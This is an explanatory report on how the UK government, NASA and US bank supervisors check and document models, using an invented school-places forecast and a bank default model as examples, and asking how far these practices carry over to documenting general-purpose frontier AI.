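# Government Model Quality Assurance and the Documentation of Frontier AI

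## What quality assurance of government models means

Governments use models to set budgets, decide how much capital a bank must hold and award exam grades. These models range from spreadsheets to large computer programs, and an error in any of them can misdirect public money or affect many people's lives. Public bodies have therefore written rules about who must check a model, what its builders must document and how much of that record the public may see. This work is called quality assurance, and it consists of the checks and records meant to show that a model is fit for its use.

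Companies that develop advanced AI face a similar problem. Other people rely on their models too, and the companies test those models, write reports on them and decide how much to publish. These developers, and the authorities that oversee them, may be able to learn from the way governments check their own models. How much they can learn depends partly on how well the government practices work, and partly on whether the two kinds of model are alike enough for the practices to transfer.

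### Models, verification and validation

*The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), the UK government's guidance on producing sound analysis, defines a model as a tool for studying or understanding part of the real world. Models often combine data with assumptions to produce numerical estimates, and they may describe what is the case, predict what might happen or prescribe what someone should do. Official definitions vary in scope. The UK government's *Quality assuring analysis*, a guide for its data specialists, covers anything with an input, a process and an output, down to "back-of-napkin-type calculations". The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the US central bank issued with two other bank regulators in April 2026, excludes simple arithmetic and any fixed set of rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. All three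 definitions include tools that turn data and assumptions into an estimate, prediction or recommendation. In AI, "model" has the related meaning of a trained system that produces outputs from inputs.

Checking a model involves both verification and validation. IEEE's *System Verification And Validation*, an overview from the engineers' professional body, describes verification as checking whether engineers built the system correctly and validation as checking whether they built the correct system. For a model, verification means checking that the builders followed the specification, and validation means checking that the model suits its users' needs and the conditions in which they will use it.

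An invented example shows how the two can differ. Suppose a council has to decide whether and where to build a new primary school. An official asks an analyst for a spreadsheet that forecasts whether the council will have enough first-year places in five years, and the analyst builds it as asked. The spreadsheet starts from 4,000 recent births, assumes from past experience that 90 per cent of those children will attend a council school, and forecasts 3,600 pupils for the schools' 3,700 places. A colleague checks every formula, reworks the sum by hand and finds no mistake. Because the forecast shows a surplus of 100 places, the council builds nothing.

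But a river divides the district. The north will have 1,800 children and 1,500 places, while the south will have 1,800 children and 2,200 places. Few parents will take a four-year-old across town every morning, so the north will be 300 places short while 400 places in the south stand empty. The spreadsheet passes verification because it meets its specification in full, but it fails validation because the council needed to know where places would run out and the spreadsheet gives only a total.

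More careful verification would not have helped, since the mistake was in the specification. Glover (2014), in *Verification and Validation for the AQuA Book*, a UK defence laboratory paper that underpins the official definitions, observes that errors often start with how people conceived the work. Glover treats validation as a joint judgment by the commissioner who asked for the work, the analyst who did it and the assurer, a person or team separate from the builders who reviews the work and reports on its quality. The colleague who checked the formulas did only the verification half of an assurer's job.

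Nothing is wrong with the spreadsheet itself, which would work quite well for estimating the council's total spending on first-year pupils. Validation therefore applies to a model together with its intended use, meaning the stated decision or task. The Federal Reserve makes the same point about banks, where a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if people misapply it. Needs also change, and the UK government's *Verification and validation*, a chapter of its guidance on managing projects, describes validation as ensuring that a solution meets the requirements of the business even if they have changed since the original design. If the council closed a school in the south, last year's validation would be little evidence that the spreadsheet still met the council's needs, even if its formulas had not changed.

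It also matters who states the intended use. In government, the analyst and the decision-maker normally work it out in conversation. The EU's AI Act has a close equivalent, "intended purpose", which *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, defines as the use that the provider intends for an AI system, including the specific context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Under this definition the provider states the intended use, and the customer's needs may be quite different.

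### What documentation is for

An assurer cannot judge whether a model meets its specification if nobody wrote the specification down. Documentation lets others check the work, tells users the model's limits, and lets outsiders hold the decision-maker to account.

The documents that help a reviewer are the specification, the design, the test results and a log of assumptions that records who made each one and why. If the council's file had contained both the request ("forecast total places") and the decision it was meant to inform ("where to build"), a reviewer could have spotted the mismatch within minutes. A reviewer with only the spreadsheet can do little more than check formulas. Glover recommends that analysts write down their understanding of the task and read it back to the commissioner, because this exposes misunderstandings early and gives everyone something to refer back to if surprises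 arise later. The written record matters even more for a black-box model, one whose inner workings are hidden or cannot readily be understood. The Government Analysis Function counts most AI models as black boxes, along with commercial models whose owners keep the workings secret. A reviewer of such a model has no formulas to read and must rely much more on evidence about its outputs.

Users need a shorter document, called an assurance statement, which summarises the checks made on a model, its known limits and the conditions on its use. The council might have told users in two sentences that the forecast is reliable for district-wide totals over the next five years, and that nobody should use it to compare neighbourhoods. Such a warning matters most for a multi-use model, which several groups use for related but different purposes. The finance team, the school planners and the transport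 office might all use the same spreadsheet, even though the analyst explained it to only one of them.

Outsiders, such as parents in the north, a local newspaper or an elected committee, must first learn that a model existed, then what the council used it for and who chose to rely on it. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a study centred on policing, describes accountability in similar terms, saying that people should be able to state what a system contributed to a decision and who answers for acting on it. A technically complete file can fail this test, since a parent cannot learn from several thousand cells of formulas who settled for a district-wide total. A public summary may be clear and still contain nothing an assurer can test. All three jobs are most needed for a business-critical model, the UK government's term for one whose errors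 could cause serious financial, legal, operational or reputational harm.

### Who gets to see the documentation

Proactive disclosure means publishing information without waiting for a request, as when the council puts the spreadsheet and its assurance statement on its website. On-request disclosure means releasing information only when an entitled person or body asks for it, as when a parent makes a freedom of information request. Regulator-only disclosure means giving information to a public authority that keeps it confidential, such as an inspectorate that reviews the council's planning.

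Confidential access may let an inspector examine material that a supplier would never publish, but the parents have to take the inspector's word for the result. Requests for information work only for people who know, or guess, that there is something to ask for. Proactive disclosure removes that obstacle but lets the publisher choose what to include, unless a rule specifies the contents.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act shows how one law can combine these forms. Companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU must publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must also keep detailed technical documentation on matters such as the model's design, training, testing and energy consumption, and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI, when asked. This disclosure is on-request because the AI Office has to ask for it, and regulator-only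 because it goes only to that office. Companies must give a separate set of documents to businesses that build the model into their own products, without waiting for a request, but they do not have to make those documents public. Readers therefore cannot tell from the word "discloses" alone who can see a developer's test results.

### General-purpose models and frontier AI

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists tasks such as producing text, images and audio or performing actions on a computer. This breadth comes from how the model is trained. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) explains that a language model can learn by filling in words that its developers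 have hidden from lines of text. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to decide beforehand what the model is for. By filling in the words, the model builds an internal representation of language, which people can then use for tasks it wasn't trained to do.

Developers usually refine the result with further training, then combine it with an interface, filters and other software to make a product. Bengio and colleagues call this product a system, to distinguish it from the model inside. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs GPT models. The model and the system may come from different companies.

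Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can drop out of the category without changing if a competitor releases a better one. For frontier models, the closest equivalent to a government model's file is the system card, a developer's published report on a model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Much of the testing of frontier models consists of benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

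### Models without a single intended use

A government department usually commissions a model to answer a question, while a company releases a general-purpose model before anyone knows most of its uses. Wang and colleagues make this contrast central to their argument about regulation. The builders of a task-specific system know its purpose from the start and often work alongside the organisation that will use it, so both can foresee most of the ways it might do harm. Many uses of a general-purpose model are hard or impossible to foresee.

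Verification is still partly possible for frontier models. A developer can write down how its model should behave, for example that it should refuse to help with certain crimes, and then test whether it does. Validation is harder because it requires a known use to validate against. Relins and Birks point out that an ordinary predictive tool can give wrong answers, but whoever defined its task had already decided what counted as a right one. Essays, analyses and advice often have no such standard. If the council's official had asked a chatbot for a briefing on school places, every figure in it could be correct and the briefing could still mislead by leaving out the river. Documentation is also harder. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) notes that when the final uses are unknown, it is also uncertain what kinds of explanation would be necessary or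 sufficient.

For government models, Glover chose to assess whether a piece of work was fit for its purpose rather than accredit methods for a stated range of purposes, which he considered bureaucratic and contrary to the research literature. A developer that tests an AI model's general abilities and then releases it to everyone comes close to the accreditation he rejected, except that nobody has fully stated the range of purposes.

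Officials reuse some models, and the Government Analysis Function warns that these multi-use models carry a greater risk of use outside their intended scope. The owner of a multi-use model can still generally name the groups that depend on it and invite them to a meeting, which the developer of a popular chatbot cannot do.

*Validity Is What You Need* (2025) takes roughly the view that validation can happen later, once an organisation has chosen a use. The paper concerns AI agents, which are systems that use a general-purpose model to carry out tasks. It treats them as applications whose success depends on validation by the people who use them and have a stake in the results. If that is right, a hospital or a council can take the commissioner's role, and much government practice carries over. Relins and Birks are much less hopeful. They argue that every product built on a general-purpose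 model inherits its open-ended output, learned bias and plausible but unreliable explanations, and that a tailored interface can make a general-purpose tool look purpose-built.

How well users can check a model's work probably depends on the task. If a council uses a model to sort letters into admissions and appeals, staff can compare the results with letters they have sorted by hand, but they have no similar check for a policy briefing. Later validation also leaves out harmful uses. Hospitals and councils won't test whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon, so whoever looks for that danger has to examine the model itself, preferably before release.

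Several kinds of evidence bear on which practices could carry over. Guidance and law set out what officials, banks and developers should do, but don't establish whether they do it. Inquiries into failed models can trace how a particular error got through and what the documents recorded at the time, but they cannot show how common errors are, because people investigate failures more readily than successes. Audits cover more models and can show how often departments follow the rules, although an auditor may find the paperwork in order and still not know whether the forecasts were good. Experiments can isolate the effect of a single practice, such as giving reviewers an explanation, but usually on simpler tasks than real reviewers face. Changes in disclosure policy allow a comparison of before and after, though other things change in the meantime. Developers' own reports are evidence of what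 a company tested and chose to publish.

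## What UK government guidance requires

In October 2012 the UK's two most senior civil servants asked Sir Nicholas Macpherson, the top official at the Treasury, to review how departments checked the models behind their policies. A competition for the West Coast rail franchise had just gone wrong. Departments told his team about just under 500 business-critical models. The team reported, in HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013), that basic checks were common but that practice varied a good deal within and between departments. Macpherson made eight recommendations:

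1. Every business-critical model should have quality assurance suited to the risks of its use, and officials should say so openly if they ran out of time for it.
2. Specialist staff should be responsible for developing, using and checking these models.
3. Each model should have a single Senior Responsible Owner throughout its life, and important advice that relies on the model should summarise the checks.
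4. Each department's accounting officer, who answers to Parliament for its spending, should confirm every year that a quality assurance framework is in place and in use.
5. Departments should plan, by the end of June 2013, how to give this work the leadership, staff, time and controls it needs.
6. They should also plan, by the same date, how to provide guidance and document their models.
7. A working group drawn from several departments should spread good practice.
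8. The Treasury should arrange an assessment of progress after 12 months.

The Senior Responsible Owner is a named official who signs to confirm that the checks were appropriate and that users understand the model's limits and main assumptions and are using the results properly. The owner need not be a specialist. If the owner cannot sign, nobody should use the model until someone has dealt with the problem. If the model's purpose changes, the owner should confirm all this again, because it is "dangerously tempting", in HM Treasury's words, to assume that a model which suited one project will suit a similar one.

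The working group produced the first edition of the Aqua Book, the Government Analysis Function's guidance, in 2015. The book extended Macpherson's principles from models to all analysis, but it offered advice and made no binding recommendations of its own. Fifteen contributors from across government worked on a new edition, according to the Government Actuary's Department's *How we wrote the AQuA Book* (2025). The Ministry of Defence dates the new edition to July 2025.

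The new edition is firmer in tone. It uses "shall" for rules that apply in all circumstances and "should" for recommendations that staff must either follow or explain not following. The UK government's *Government functional standard GovS 010* (2025), which covers all analysis by or for central government, lists the book among guidance that people "should" follow. So even the book's mandatory rules seem to rest on a recommendation, although separate Treasury rules make accounting officers answerable for having suitable checks in place.

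### Who does what

The 2025 edition has four roles, one more than the 2015 edition. The commissioner requests the analysis, agrees the approach and accepts the result as fit for purpose. The analyst designs the work, carries it out and does the first round of checks. The assurer reviews those checks, adds any others that seem necessary and reports errors to the analyst. The approver, whose role is new, scrutinises the work of the analyst and the assurer and confirms that the assurance was adequate. A team can fill any of these roles, but one person must be accountable for each.

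On a quick or simple job one person may hold several roles, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people. How independent the assurer should be depends on the importance, size and complexity of the work. A colleague from the same office could be enough for a small spreadsheet, while a complex and risky model may need an external auditor. Some departments have developed their own reviewers. The Government Analysis Function describes a small team at the tax authority that reviews a sample of its business-critical models, and sessions at the energy department where staff practise on a sabotaged model.

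The approver may also be called the senior responsible officer, so the role partly continues Macpherson's idea of a single owner. The functional standard, updated a month after the book came out, still has only three roles and makes the commissioner responsible for formally approving the results, so departments have to reconcile it with the book.

The mandatory rules apply mainly to the people who build and check the analysis. The assurer "shall" review the analyst's checks and the approver "shall" review the evidence, but the guidance only recommends that the commissioner "should" use the analysis as specified and respect its limits.

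### The four stages and their documents

An analytical project goes through four stages, often with some going back and forth between them.

| Stage | Main documents | Who reviews or signs |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement and scoping | Specification | Commissioner signs; assurer may review |
| Design | Design document, including planned checks | Commissioner signs; assurer reviews the plan |
| Analysis | Logs of assumptions, data and decisions; record of checks; user and technical documentation | Assurer reviews the work and its checks |
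| Delivery, communication and sign-off | Assurance statement, test results, limits on use, any sunset date | Approver signs |

The guidance is for central government, but the council's forecast of school places is a convenient case for testing it. The specification records the question, its context, the limits of the work, the acceptable level of risk and the assurance required. The council might well have found its mistake at this stage if it had recorded how the forecast would inform the decision.

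If the commissioner and the analyst had both missed the point, the assurer might not have caught it, because the assurer doesn't have to take part in scoping. The Government Analysis Function also blurs its own distinction between verification and validation. It calls the specification a reference for later validation, but its example is confirming that the analysis meets the specification. The book defines that check as verification, and the council's spreadsheet would have passed it.

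The design document sets out the methods, inputs, software and planned checks. Its reviewer should consider whether the plan is likely to meet the commissioner's needs as well as whether it will work as intended. For complex work, the Government Analysis Function advises bringing in independent subject experts.

The analyst keeps three logs during the analysis stage. Each entry in the assumptions log should describe the assumption, estimate its effect and reliability, and record who made it, when, why and with whose approval. The council assumed that 90 per cent of 4,000 children would attend its schools. Each percentage point represents 40 pupils, so the forecast surplus of 100 places disappears if the true figure reaches 92.5 per cent. Seeing that entry might have made a commissioner less confident in the decision not to build. The data log records the sources, and the decisions log records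 choices such as using a single total, which would matter to parents in the north.

User documentation is mandatory even if the analyst is the only user. It should cover the methods considered, the difficulties encountered, the checks performed and any conditions the analysis depends on. At delivery the assurer, or sometimes the analyst, reports to the approver on the state of the checks. The package should include an assurance statement "where appropriate", and should either provide for regular review or give a sunset date, after which nobody should use the model. Data can also have a sunset date, after which someone should review or refresh them. The council might retire its forecast after a year, when new birth figures arrive.

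The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, gives a similar minimum list for any well-documented model in its *Framework to review models* (2022). It adds proof of the owner's sign-off and a succession plan. The plan matters because models often stay in use after the people who built them have moved to other posts.

### How much checking is enough

Checking should be proportionate to the risk and complexity of the work. The Government Analysis Function lists ten factors, including how heavily the decision depends on the analysis, how new the method is, whether the analysis reuses old work and how much the result will affect the public. More demanding checks are done in addition to the simpler ones. In the 2015 edition's example, a low-risk project needs little beyond version control and the analyst's own tests, while a riskier one also needs reviews by colleagues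 and outsiders.

To assess business risk, staff combine the effect an error would have with the likelihood of an error occurring. *Proportionality*, a draft of the relevant chapter that had no official status, gives an example of the matrix cell by cell:

| Effect of an error | Highly unlikely | Unlikely | Realistic possibility | Likely or probable | Highly likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Very low | Very low | Low | Low | Medium |
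| Moderate | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Major | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Severe | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Critical | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |

Suppose the council judges that leaving 300 children without a nearby school would be a severe effect. The analyst has never forecast school places before and nobody who knows the district has seen the work, so an error is likely. The risk is therefore high, and under the published guidance the council should not tolerate it. The council must consider further checks or, if those are not possible, abandoning the analysis or transferring the risk. If it has to go ahead anyway, the commissioner should fully understand the danger.

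The council asks an admissions officer to review the design, and the analyst adds separate forecasts for north and south. An error is now unlikely, which makes the risk medium, and the council can proceed only if the commissioner agrees. The analyst then runs the model on births from earlier years and finds that its forecasts match enrolment on each side of the river. An error is now highly unlikely, so the risk is low. The assessment has moved only from right to left, because the analyst can make errors less likely but usually can't reduce their effect. If the effect would be critical, no number of checks can bring the risk below medium.

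The risk rating depends heavily on who fills in the matrix. The analyst who forgot the river might have rated an error unlikely, since the sums were simple and the formulas were right. That would have led to a medium risk rating and perhaps a quick second check of the formulas.

Using the matrix also requires a decision whose effects somebody can rate. A general-purpose model used for both birthday poems and medical advice belongs in several rows. The guidance comes closest to addressing this problem in a remark that analysis with many purposes, such as population projections, may need more checking than any single decision based on it would warrant.

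### Black-box models

The 2025 edition has passages on black-box models at every stage, written for departments that use such a model to answer a question, whether they built it or bought it. Staff should assess the business risk in the same structured way as for any other model, but the Government Analysis Function acknowledges that it may be hard to make the analysis transparent, find the right mix of experts and identify possible remedies.

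At scoping, the commissioner and analyst should discuss whether a black-box model is appropriate for the problem, considering ethics, data protection law and the organisation's skills. The analyst should then define the situation to be modelled and what the model should predict. Both steps depend on knowing the model's purpose, as does much of the later testing. The usual method is to build the model with part of the data, validate it on a separate part and test the final version on data that played no role in its design. This works when the right answers are known. For generative AI, the book suggests comparing outputs with "ground truths", or answers already known to be correct, but a policy briefing has none.

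The guidance puts more weight on the design of these models and on validation of their outputs by domain experts. A department that forecasts hospital admissions knows which experts to ask, but a chatbot developer would need experts in nearly every subject and would have to guess which questions to show them. Analysts should also assess the quality of the data used to train a pre-trained model, though this may be difficult if the supplier keeps the data secret.

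Automatic checks depend less on knowing the users. Under the guidance, analysts should consider building tests that flag unexpected behaviour, especially in a model that makes regular decisions, and should verify and validate those tests. A developer could run similar checks across all its customers and notice, for example, a sudden rise in garbled answers. Subtly bad advice is harder to test for, because someone must first decide what good advice would be in each case.

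After delivery, the approver may be responsible for reporting regularly to the commissioner on the model's "health". A model trained on old data can become less accurate as conditions change (data drift), so the design should include a timetable or threshold for retraining. The approver must also sign off that the department has addressed all the risks and ethical considerations, possibly after consulting an ethics committee. A department that adopts a general-purpose model for one task can do most of this, but the model's developer has no single commissioner to report to.

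### Multi-use models

For multi-use models, the guidance relies mainly on a steering group. A senior officer from the development team chairs the group, and each major group of users sends a senior representative. If users' requirements conflict, the analyst can use structured methods to reach a shared understanding of the problem. The National Audit Office advises reviewers to check that the steering group exists and that the relevant people use it to challenge the model. This approach depends on knowing who the users are. A chatbot developer could invite its largest business customers, but they might not represent the many people who use the chatbot at home.

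Large models may consist of modules with different analysts and assurers. The Government Analysis Function wants staff to check each module and how the modules work together, and it suggests suites of tests to confirm that a change in one place has not caused problems elsewhere. Checking how modules work together requires less knowledge of the users than a steering group does. Such checks may suit an AI product, which has separate filters, an interface and a model, better than the model itself, which doesn't divide neatly into parts that different people could assure.

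Analysts should explain a model's purpose and limits very clearly to all users to guard against use outside its intended scope, and they may test the wording on different groups first. This presumes that the model has an intended scope. If a company advertises its model as good for almost anything, it has few out-of-scope uses to warn people about.

An older rule from HM Treasury may be more useful here. When officials want to apply an existing model to a new policy, the new customer is responsible for ensuring, in consultation with the model's owner, that it suits the purpose. The people running the model should consider writing a specification for the new need and comparing it with what the model can do. The customer and owner then either accept the risk from any gap or commission changes, with proportionate further checks. The functional standard has a related rule that a named officer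 should approve any use of a model beyond its original purpose if a profession has adopted that model as recommended practice.

These rules do not require the builder to foresee every use, but a new customer needs enough information about the model's limits to make the comparison, and an owner who will answer questions. A policy team can usually call the owner of a model in another department, while a small charity that uses a commercial chatbot probably can't get the same help from the chatbot's developer.

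### The same elements at NASA

NASA, the US space agency, developed its rules partly in response to the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Its *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) contains 43 requirements. They bind a project only if its own directives adopt them, but NASA highly recommends them for critical decisions. The standard shares many elements with the UK guidance, including a statement of intended use, validation against that use, records of data and assumptions, technical review and reports on uncertainty. Both set the level of scrutiny by risk, but NASA combines the consequences of a decision with the model's influence on it, while the UK matrix combines the effect of an error with its likelihood.

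NASA distinguishes more precisely between kinds of use. Suppose engineers build a model of a crew capsule landing in water. Its intended use is the purpose they expect it to serve. After testing, they might limit its permissible use to landings below a certain speed. If a colleague wants to study a particular landing, that is a proposed use. It becomes an accepted use only if an assessment shows that the model is sufficient for it. The actual use is what people do with the model.

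The standard also assesses the model's capability separately from its results in a particular application. The capability assessment covers matters such as the data, verification and validation during development, while the results assessment covers the inputs, the uncertainty and whether this use is acceptable. A similar division might suit general-purpose AI, with the developer reporting on capability and the customer assessing each use. But NASA's capability assessment includes validation against intended uses, so a developer could not complete it with general test scores alone.

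In a handbook to the standard, NASA (2026) expects the methods to work for most AI that predicts how a real system will respond, such as a fast substitute for a physics simulation. They may be less suitable for generative chatbots, image generators and transcription tools that only support the work, for which engineers should use criteria from the AI field instead. NASA makes an exception for note-taking tools when the detailed accuracy of the notes is critical, for example during verification tests.

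## What bank supervisors require, and why US guidance leaves out generative AI

The UK government and NASA wrote their rules mainly for their own projects. Bank supervisors write rules for private companies, so their position is much like that of the authorities that now oversee AI developers. A bank builds or buys its own models and knows far more about them than any official does, so supervisors have to describe what good checking looks like and then send examiners to assess how well the bank does it.

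The comparison between banks and frontier developers is imperfect. A bank uses most of its models itself, for example to decide who gets a loan, and loses money if they are wrong. A frontier developer supplies its model to other people, who bear many of the consequences of its errors. In that respect, a bank is more like a hospital that adopts a chatbot than like the company that trained it.

For 15 years the main US guidance on model risk management was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance covers banks' own models, not those the Federal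 Reserve runs in its stress tests.

### Which models matter

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce numerical estimates from data. The council's forecast of school places is too simple to count as a model under this definition, though the UK government would want someone to check it.

Suppose a bank has lent $10 billion to small businesses and uses a model to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. Part of the risk of using the model is inherent in it, and rises with its complexity, the number of assumptions behind it and the weakness of its data. The rest, which the agencies call materiality, depends on what the bank does with the results and combines exposure with purpose. Exposure is how much the output matters to the bank's decisions, and the bank can measure it by the size of the loan portfolio,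 here $10 billion. Purpose is a matter of judgment, but a model that helps a bank manage its financial risks or meet a regulatory requirement generally ranks above one that does neither.

The default model is material on both counts and warrants rigorous oversight. A model that predicts demand in the staff canteen is not material, and the bank might only list it, monitor it and watch for changes that could make it material. Like the UK risk matrix, this approach rates a model in the setting where people use it, so two banks can need to treat similar models quite differently.

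Banks should also assess the risk of their models in aggregate, because several models may rely on the same data, method or assumption and go wrong together. The same concern would arise if a bank built many of its tools on one general-purpose model. A bank needs a model inventory to see these connections. The inventory records the models the bank is using or developing, with enough information to understand their risks individually and in aggregate. The Federal Reserve describes the inventory as common industry practice rather than a requirement.

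### Effective challenge and validation

The agencies want critical analysis throughout a model's life from people who can provide "effective challenge". These people need the expertise to find a fault, the independence to be objective, and the standing to get the fault fixed. The last condition goes further than the UK's description of an assurer, who reports errors to the analyst. If a junior reviewer notices that the loan default model's data all come from years of steady growth, but the head of lending can ignore the warning, the review does not count as effective challenge.

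Reviewers assess a model's conceptual soundness by examining its design, assumptions, choice of data and the tests its developers ran. For the default model, they might ask whether data from good years can reveal much about a recession. For models with no theory that a reviewer can usefully examine, the agencies suggest measures of interpretability (how far people can tell what drives the outputs) or comparisons with other models.

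Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened. If the average estimate is 2 per cent, the bank should expect about 400 of its 20,000 borrowers to default. If 600 do, the model has underestimated defaults by a third, and the bank has to find out why. Outcomes analysis can expose a fault that no reviewer thought of, but only after the bank has made the loans. A review of conceptual soundness can catch a problem before then. Banks also test models on past data (back-testing), which shortens the wait but can't show how a model will perform in conditions missing from the data.

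Monitoring continues after approval because products, customers and markets change. When a model's performance falls outside the limits the bank has set, the bank may rebuild the model or apply an overlay, which is an adjustment to the output. Adding one percentage point to every estimate would raise expected defaults to 600, but it would not help the bank identify the risky borrowers.

A bank should generally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the bank should tell the people affected about the model's limits and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A bank that wants to use the model for something beyond its original purpose, such as credit cards, should consider analyzing the new use further. This resembles HM Treasury's rule for reusing a model, except that the Treasury names the person responsible.

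The agencies also say that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk staff. A bank therefore has some freedom over which department its reviewers work in, but the agencies still want it to deal with conflicts of interest, such as those that can arise from the reporting lines of developers and validators.

### Models the bank cannot see inside

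Many banks buy models, and a supplier may withhold the code, data or method. The Federal Reserve and its partners say the same principles apply to these models. The bank, or an outsider it hires, should validate the model and understand its design, development data and performance. The bank should then do its own monitoring and outcomes analysis, and document and justify any changes it makes to suit its business.

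If our bank had bought its default model, it could still run the model on past borrowers and count how many of their defaults it predicted. The bank would learn a lot about how the model performs on its own customers without seeing the code. Understanding the development data is harder because the supplier may keep it secret, and the bank's main leverage is its ability to buy from someone else. A bank that rents access to a frontier model has the same difficulty, usually with fewer suppliers to choose from.

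The rules on suppliers are also changing. In September 2026 the three agencies and the credit union regulator asked for comments on proposed guidance about third-party risk, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). They extended the comment period in November.

### What changed from 2011

The Federal Reserve's 2011 letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, applied to every banking organisation the Fed supervised, with allowance for size, complexity and use of models. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to organisations with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller ones only if their models or activities create unusual risk. The law firm Davis Polk describes the new approach as more principles-based. The OCC bulletin that announced the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew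 the agency's model risk handbook for examiners and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

Under SR 26-2, non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but a footnote adds that supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. So an examiner who finds that nobody has ever validated the $10 billion default model can't criticize the bank just for ignoring the guidance, but could argue that the bank is being run unsafely. The footnote cites regulations that the agencies already had, which suggests that the statement about non-compliance partly restates their existing position.

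How much this matters depends on how easily examiners can make the argument about safety. In August 2026 the OCC (2026) and the FDIC issued a final rule on unsafe or unsound practices and on "matters requiring attention", a formal kind of supervisory criticism. The OCC said it wanted to focus on the most significant risks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue criticism, because the policies could obstruct oversight of dangers from AI.

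### Why the agencies left out generative AI

The third footnote of SR 26-2 says that generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks, are "novel and rapidly evolving" and that, "as such, they are not within the scope of this guidance". The agencies add that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. Other AI models remain in scope, so the guidance would cover our bank's default model if it were a neural network, but not a chatbot that drafts memos about the same borrowers.

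Perhaps the agencies thought their method did not suit generative AI. A memo written by a chatbot is not a quantitative estimate that the bank can check against results a year later. The chatbot may also answer the same question differently on different days, and its supplier may update it at times the bank does not choose.

But much of the method would still apply. The bank knows what the memos are for and how many loans depend on them, so it can judge materiality. It can put the chatbot in its inventory and appoint reviewers with the authority to stop its use. The agencies tell banks to validate products whose code they can't see, and they left other kinds of AI in scope, so secrecy and opacity can't explain the exclusion. Outcomes analysis is even possible for some uses. If the bank asks the chatbot to estimate a company's chance of default from its accounts, staff can score the answers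 as they score the default model's. The agencies may have needed an explicit exclusion because their definition could have covered a use like this.

Six months earlier, however, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, had told the White House that the principles of model risk management should apply to banks' use of AI, and had asked regulators to clarify how.

The agencies' own words fit better with postponement. They gave novelty and speed as their reasons, and the OCC announced in the same bulletin that they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. The three agencies and two others had made a similar request in March 2021, before chatbots became widely used. That request asked how financial institutions used and governed AI, as regreport.info's *Agencies’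 RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention* (2021) described.

The new request does not appear to have come out by early December 2026, more than seven months after the promise. In June it was still a plan, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, although regulators were already questioning banks privately about AI. By October, regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese technology or deployed AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to people familiar with the discussions cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

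### What examiners received instead

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners to assess banks' use of AI. Following a recent executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, because SR 26-2 already covers the rest.

Its central principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow. The OCC suggests that banks rate a system by those consequences, its authority to act and how closely people supervise it, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple agent that follows fixed rules but can initiate transactions might therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. Under SR 26-2, the simple agent would probably not count as a model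 because it only follows fixed rules.

The framework also changes what a statement of intended use might contain. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a bank may document what a system is and isn't designed to do, who may invoke it, which data it may reach, which actions it could take and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank could state that the memo-drafting chatbot may read a borrower's accounts but may not email the borrower or change a credit limit. Staff can test those limits even if they disagree about what makes a good memo.

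The OCC says some of the existing model risk principles may be instructive for generative AI. Banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to the consequences of the use, the pace of change, the unpredictability of outputs and their reliance on suppliers or on continuously updated models. Most of these factors also make the method look unsuitable for generative AI, but the OCC treats them as reasons to adjust it. Postponement is therefore the more convincing explanation for the April exclusion, although the agencies probably postponed partly because the method is hard to fit to generative AI.

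The agencies could also have left out generative AI because they wanted to regulate lightly. In the same document, they narrowed the guidance to larger banks and said it would not be grounds for criticizing them. The OCC says that its November framework, which places no new requirements on banks, is consistent with the executive order in supporting "reasonable adoption" of AI. The agencies have published nothing that shows whether they were being cautious about a new technology or were reluctant to burden the industry.

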